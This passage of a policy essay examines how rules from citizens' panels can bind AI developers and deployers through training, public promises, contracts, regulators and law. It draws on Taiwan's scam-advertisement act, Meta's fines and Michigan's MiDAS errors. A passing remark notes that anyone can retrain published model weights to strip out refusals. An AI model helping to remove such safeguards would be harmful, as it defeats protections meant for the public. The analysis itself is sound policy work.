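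The researchers turned the disagreements into proposed amendments, partly with the help of AI. OpenAI's internal reviewers adopted some, deferred others and rejected the rest. The company had reason to be cautious, because participants judged each answer on its own, without considering, for example, whether a looser rule might help someone manipulate voters on a large scale. But participants never saw the final proposals, so they couldn't say whether OpenAI had understood them.

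Changing the rules doesn't guarantee that the models will follow them. Earlier that year, OpenAI wrote in *Sharing the latest Model Spec* that its models had become much better at following the document but still had significant room to improve. *Our approach to the Model Spec* says OpenAI is still investing in this kind of public feedback.

Training has one advantage over the stronger methods, which is that it changes a model's behavior for every customer in every country without any inspector. But only the developer decides what goes into the training, and the developer can reverse a change in the next version without telling anyone.

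### A company promises to comply

A developer could publicly promise to follow a panel's rule. In the United States, breaking such a promise can be illegal. The Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits deceptive practices, and the Commission considers a claim deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices. The Commission doesn't have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone.

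The Commission can rarely fine a company for a first deceptive claim, but it can obtain an order that requires the company to do what it claimed, and seek penalties if the company violates it. Facebook accepted such an order over its privacy promises in 2012, and in 2019 it paid $5 billion to settle charges that it had violated the order.

In October 2026 the Commission confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer protection violations, CBS News reported. The Commission had reportedly asked for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives, according to Axios. These inquiries may show how far the Commission will hold developers to their safety claims, but they won't test a promise to obey a citizens' panel, because no major developer appears to have made one.

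Companies have good reason to keep such promises vague. A single unapproved payment would disprove "our agent never makes a payment without your approval," but "we listen to the public" is almost impossible to disprove. A company can also withdraw a promise before breaking it. The Commission chooses which cases to bring, so even a clear breach may go unpunished, though state attorneys general can often sue under similar state laws.

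### A public buyer writes the rule into a contract

A county that buys an AI system can write a panel's rule into the contract. The contract could list the decisions the system may make alone, require the developer to give notice before it updates the model, and let the county repeat its safety test after each update.

The penalty has to be larger than what the company saves by breaking the rule. Onondaga County agreed to pay $350,000 for the first year of its system. If the county could withhold $70,000 for a breach, but following the rule cost the company $100,000 a year, the company would come out $30,000 ahead by breaking it. If the county could cancel the contract instead, the company could lose the whole $350,000.

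The contract binds only the company that signs it. Many companies that sell to counties build their products on another developer's model, and the contract doesn't bind that developer. Residents usually can't enforce the contract because they are not parties to it. If the county's managers find the rule inconvenient, they can stop enforcing it or quietly drop it when the contract is renewed. This would be harder if the county published the contract and an auditor reported on it each year.

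A small county may also find no company willing to accept its terms. Public agencies can improve their bargaining position by all asking for the same terms. The GovAI Coalition, which the city of San José started in 2023, shares standard contract terms for AI among agencies across the United States.

### A regulator has to answer the panel or apply its rule

A request is easy to ignore if no regulator enforces it. Kyi and colleagues describe how "Do Not Track", a setting people could use to ask websites not to track them across the internet, failed partly because few browsers supported it well and nobody could make websites comply. California later gave legal force to a similar signal, Global Privacy Control. In 2022 the cosmetics chain Sephora paid $1.2 million to settle the state's claims against it, including that it had ignored the signal.

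A panel's decision could bind developers in the same way. Kyi and colleagues imagine one of their consent assemblies deciding whether a company may train generative AI on data it has already collected. If a regulator had to apply that decision, the company could not proceed without the assembly's consent. A weaker rule would only require the regulator to publish a reasoned reply by a fixed date. No AI regulator seems to have either duty yet.

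A duty to reply binds only the regulator, and developers don't have to change anything unless the regulator adopts the panel's rule. The regulator could reject the rule with empty reasons, though a court might order it to give better ones. A duty to apply the rule would bind developers directly, but it would give the panel the kind of power Lafont objects to. In either case, the legislature would have to create the duty, and the regulator could act only within the powers the legislature had given it.

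### A legislature or referendum makes the rule law

A law can bind every developer and deployer within a country's jurisdiction, including those that never agreed to it. Courts and regulators enforce it, and the people it protects can sometimes sue. Companies can still lobby for exceptions or wait for a parliament more sympathetic to them.

A referendum gives a rule more protection from later governments. In California, for example, the legislature generally can't amend a law that voters passed by initiative unless the law allows it or voters agree. That would be a drawback for an AI rule that needs frequent updating. Companies can use referendums too, as in 2020, when Uber, Lyft and other firms spent about $200 million on a successful California initiative that exempted them from treating their drivers as employees.

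### Taiwan's law on scam advertisements

Taiwan imposed legal duties on foreign technology companies about four months after a deliberative poll. Online investment scams had multiplied, and generative AI was making it easier for fraudsters to impersonate people.

The Ministry of Digital Affairs held the poll on 23 March 2024 and describes it in *「Utilizing AI to Enhance Information Integrity」Citizens’ Deliberative Assembly*. The ministry texted 200,000 random numbers and received 1,760 valid replies. The organizers selected people to match the population in sex, age and region, and 447 attended. They spent an afternoon in 44 online groups on Stanford's platform and questioned eight experts. About 88% had a college degree, so the group was far from balanced by education.

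Accounts differ on what the participants wanted. In an interview on archive.tw (2025), a site with transcripts of Audrey Tang's conversations, Tang, who was digital minister at the time, recalled three demands:

- Political advertisements should carry a digital signature that proves who placed them.
- Platforms should pay for losses caused by unsigned advertisements.
- The government should slow connections to a foreign platform that refuses to accept liability.

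In the ministry's report, the subject was instead how large platforms should use AI to protect "information integrity". None of the survey results the report lists concerns liability for advertisements, though the demands Tang remembers may have come up in the group discussions. The closest survey question was whether the government should heavily fine platforms that damage information integrity by misusing AI. After the discussions, 85.5% agreed, down 4.4 percentage points.

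The government then moved quickly. It consulted the big technology companies in April, and Tang summed up their answer as "just expensive". The cabinet approved an anti-fraud package on 9 May (Focus Taiwan, *Cabinet proposes making major online platforms liable for fraudulent content*, 2024). The legislature amended the electronic signatures law that month and passed the Fraud Crime Hazard Prevention Act in July.

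The Act covers Google, YouTube, LINE, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, according to the Ministry of Digital Affairs (2024). Winkler Partners' *Online Advertising Platforms’ Anti-Fraud Liability in Taiwan*, an analysis by a Taipei law firm, sets out what these platforms must do:

- verify the identity of advertisers and of whoever pays for the advertisements
- disclose those identities, and label any likeness of a person that someone made with AI
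- remove or block a suspected scam within 24 hours of learning about it or receiving official notice, and suspend the advertiser's account
- appoint a legal representative in Taiwan if they have no office there.

A platform that fails to act on a suspected scam may have to compensate the victims jointly with the advertiser. Fines normally range from NT$200,000 to NT$10 million (about $6,900 to $345,000). For serious or persistent violations, the government can also slow traffic to the platform or block it.

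### Did the poll cause the law?

The government had started legislating before the poll, although Tang says that the ministry "translated those ideas into law". A 2023 law already required platforms to verify advertisers of financial products. Two weeks before the poll, the Taipei Times (2024) quoted Tang urging the legislature to pass the electronic signature amendments. Four days after the poll, Tang told Stanford students that the ministry would soon be responsible for regulating online advertising platforms (archive.tw, 2024). In its report, the ministry claims only that the results "correspond" to the draft law.

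About 90% of participants already supported fines before the discussions, and most of this support remained after an afternoon of hearing the other side. That could help a minister facing companies that call a rule too expensive, but the discussions created neither the law nor the demand for fines.

### How well the law has worked

Internal Meta documents obtained by Reuters show why the company complied (*Meta created 'playbook' to fend off pressure to crack down on scammers*, republished by Interaksyon, 2026). Regulators had told Meta they would fine it $180,000 for each unverified scam advertisement. Meta's staff calculated that the fines would exceed all its profits in Taiwan, so leaving the market would be cheaper than disobeying. Meta estimated that advertisements that broke its rules on false advertising or banned products brought in about $342 million a year there. Fines for 1,900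 advertisements would have equaled that income.

The actual fines have been far smaller. In 2025 Taiwan fined Meta about $590,000 for four violations, less than 0.2% of the $342 million. Meta seems to have responded to the threat of much larger fines, and that threat may weaken if the government never carries it out. In September 2026 opposition legislators complained that fines averaged only NT$31,000 (about $1,000) per case, according to the Taiwanese broadcaster SETN's *詐騙2年狂撈1643億！藍營批Meta賺黑心錢 曝數發部每案「平均罰3.1萬」*. The lowest fine for a platform is NT$200,000, so their average presumably includes many cases that led to no fine.

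Taiwan's ministry told Reuters that scam advertisements involving investments had fallen by 96% and those involving impersonation by 94%. In tests in markets with compulsory verification, Meta found an immediate fall of up to 29%. These results can both be right because Meta measured the effect of verification alone, while the ministry's figures cover about a year in which it also scanned advertisements with its own AI system and opened a portal where citizens could report scams.

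Tang exaggerated in saying that people in Taiwan no longer see deepfake advertisements on Facebook or YouTube. In August 2026 the Ministry of Digital Affairs fined Meta NT$5 million over the disclosure of AI-generated likenesses and another NT$5 million over its handling of scam advertisements, as SETN's *涉違詐防條例挨罰千萬 Meta：逾99%時限內處置完成* reported. Meta said in response that it had dealt with more than 99% of the reported links within 24 hours. According to the ministry, Meta has removed 10.9 million scam advertisements in Taiwan since March 2024, or more than 12,000 a day.

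Another binding law in Taiwan has failed completely. Since 2023, election candidates who appear in a deepfake have been able to ask the police to examine it. If the police confirm that it is fake, the candidate can demand its removal, and platforms must comply within two days. Lin found in *Taiwan's Election Needs a Deepfake Law That Works* (2026) that nobody had reported an election deepfake through this procedure in three years, and blames safeguards meant to protect free speech. Victims have to do much less under the scam law, because platforms must check advertisers before anyone complains.

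### One rule, six ways

Suppose a panel decides that "a human makes the final decision on benefits", and a state agency uses software to assess claims. A woman loses her housing benefit, then discovers that no caseworker read her file. She can usually appeal and argue that she qualifies for the benefit. The table shows what she could do about the missing human decision:

| How the rule reaches the developer | What the rule becomes | What she can do |
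|---|---|---|
| **Consultation** | A finding in a report that the developer reads | Complain to a company that owes her nothing |
| **Training** | The model declines to refuse a claim and asks for a caseworker | Very little, if the agency treats the model's score as a refusal |
| **Public promise** | The developer advertises that its product never refuses a claim by itself | Report the false claim to a consumer protection authority, which may not take the case |
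| **Contract** | The software can't send a refusal until a caseworker enters reasons | Ask the agency to enforce its own contract |
| **Regulator** | A standard for benefits software, or published reasons for rejecting the rule | Complain to the regulator if it adopted the standard |
| **Law** | A refusal is invalid unless a caseworker decided it | Ask a tribunal to cancel the refusal |

Only the law gives her a remedy she can use herself, and only if the legislature writes it in. But a law takes the longest to pass, so the agency could put the rule in its next contract while the legislature debates. The contract would also require the software to block an unsigned refusal, which would help her more than a right to complain afterwards.

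The panel's rule needs rewording under any of these options. It covers approvals too, so families who clearly qualify might wait weeks for a signature. The legislature could let software approve claims and require a human only for refusals and cuts, as in California's health insurance laws and Georgia's bill. It would also have to define what the human does.

### Human approval that becomes a formality

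If the software sends a caseworker 300 proposed refusals in a 7.5-hour working day, she has 90 seconds for each. She can sign them all, and the agency can truthfully report that a human made every decision.

Michigan's experience suggests that human involvement may not be enough. Between 2013 and 2015, the state's unemployment agency used a system called MiDAS to detect fraud. When the agency later reviewed about 22,000 cases that the system had decided alone, it found that about 93% of the fraud findings were wrong. Staff had some part in about 31,000 other cases, and around 44% of those findings were also wrong. Staff may have seen different kinds of case, so the two rates aren't directly comparable, but 44% is a very high error rate for a process that involves people.

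A rule can require a test of whether the caseworker is really deciding. Each month, the agency could slip 50 invented claims into her queue, each with a wrong recommendation to refuse. Her signature is a meaningful check if she catches 45 of the errors, but close to meaningless if she approves 40 of the refusals. An independent auditor should choose the claims, because the agency has an interest in choosing easy ones. The agency would also have to give her enough time and make sure that overruling the software doesn't count against her.

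Developers cannot guarantee any of this. They can require a click before the software sends a refusal, but the agency decides how many files each caseworker gets.

### Models and companies beyond a panel's reach

Some developers give up control of their models by publishing the weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves. Anyone can then download a copy, run it on their own computers, and retrain it to remove its refusals, often cheaply. If the benefits agency ran such a model itself, the developer might not know. The developer also couldn't recall the model if a panel later objected to how the agency used it.

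Other developers are out of reach because they are abroad. Taiwan had influence over Meta because Meta earned a lot of money there and didn't want to lose access to Taiwanese users. A foreign developer with no staff, assets or sales in the country has much less reason to fear a fine. The government could block its website, but not every copy of a downloadable model.

A national rule can also push harm across borders. When a reporter tried to place a test scam advertisement, Meta's system ruled out Taiwan and Singapore but accepted other countries, the Taipei Times (2025) reported. The documents that Reuters obtained show that when Meta blocked advertisements in Taiwan, its system showed them more often elsewhere. Meta's staff warned that regulators in those countries might then act too. On 3 December 2026 the European Commission announced a preliminary finding that Meta's handling of scam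 advertisements broke EU law, according to AsiaOne's *EU regulator calls on Meta to overhaul how it handles scam ads* (2026). Benefits decisions would not move abroad, because each agency serves its own residents.

General-purpose models pose a different problem, because their developers can't foresee every use. A caseworker could paste a claim into an ordinary chatbot and ask for the three strongest reasons to refuse it. A law student practicing for an exam might send the same request. Answering both could help the caseworker evade the rule, but refusing both would make the model less useful to the student. The developer can't reliably tell the two users apart, but the agency knows who its caseworkers are and what they are supposed to be doing.

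### When to bind the deployer instead

Taiwan's Act regulates the platforms that sell advertising space, not the companies whose AI tools fraudsters use to fake a celebrity's face. The platforms are few, easy to identify and able to stop an advertisement before anyone sees it.

For most rules about particular tasks, the deployer is in a similar position. The benefits agency knows what it uses the software for, whichever model the software runs on. It employs the caseworkers, it answers to a local legislature, and the people it harms know whom to sue. In 2022 Michigan agreed to pay $20 million to settle a lawsuit by people whom its agency had wrongly accused of fraud. A duty on the agency would apply whether the model came from California, from China or as a free download.

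But putting all the duties on deployers would be unfair and sometimes useless. A county can't see how a developer trained its model, or notice that an update has changed which calls the bot treats as emergencies. Small deployers may also have to accept whatever terms the developer offers, which is why the British parliamentary committee on human rights worried about developers passing their liability on to them.

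Each duty should therefore fall on whoever can carry it out. The agency would have to give caseworkers enough time, test them with invented claims and cancel any refusal that nobody had properly considered. The developer would have to report known error rates, give notice of updates and keep earlier versions available while the agency tests new ones. It would also have to build software that can't send a refusal by itself and that records what the caseworker saw and for how long. Some rules can bind only the developer because the user won't obey them, such as a rule that a model must never help anyone make a biological weapon.
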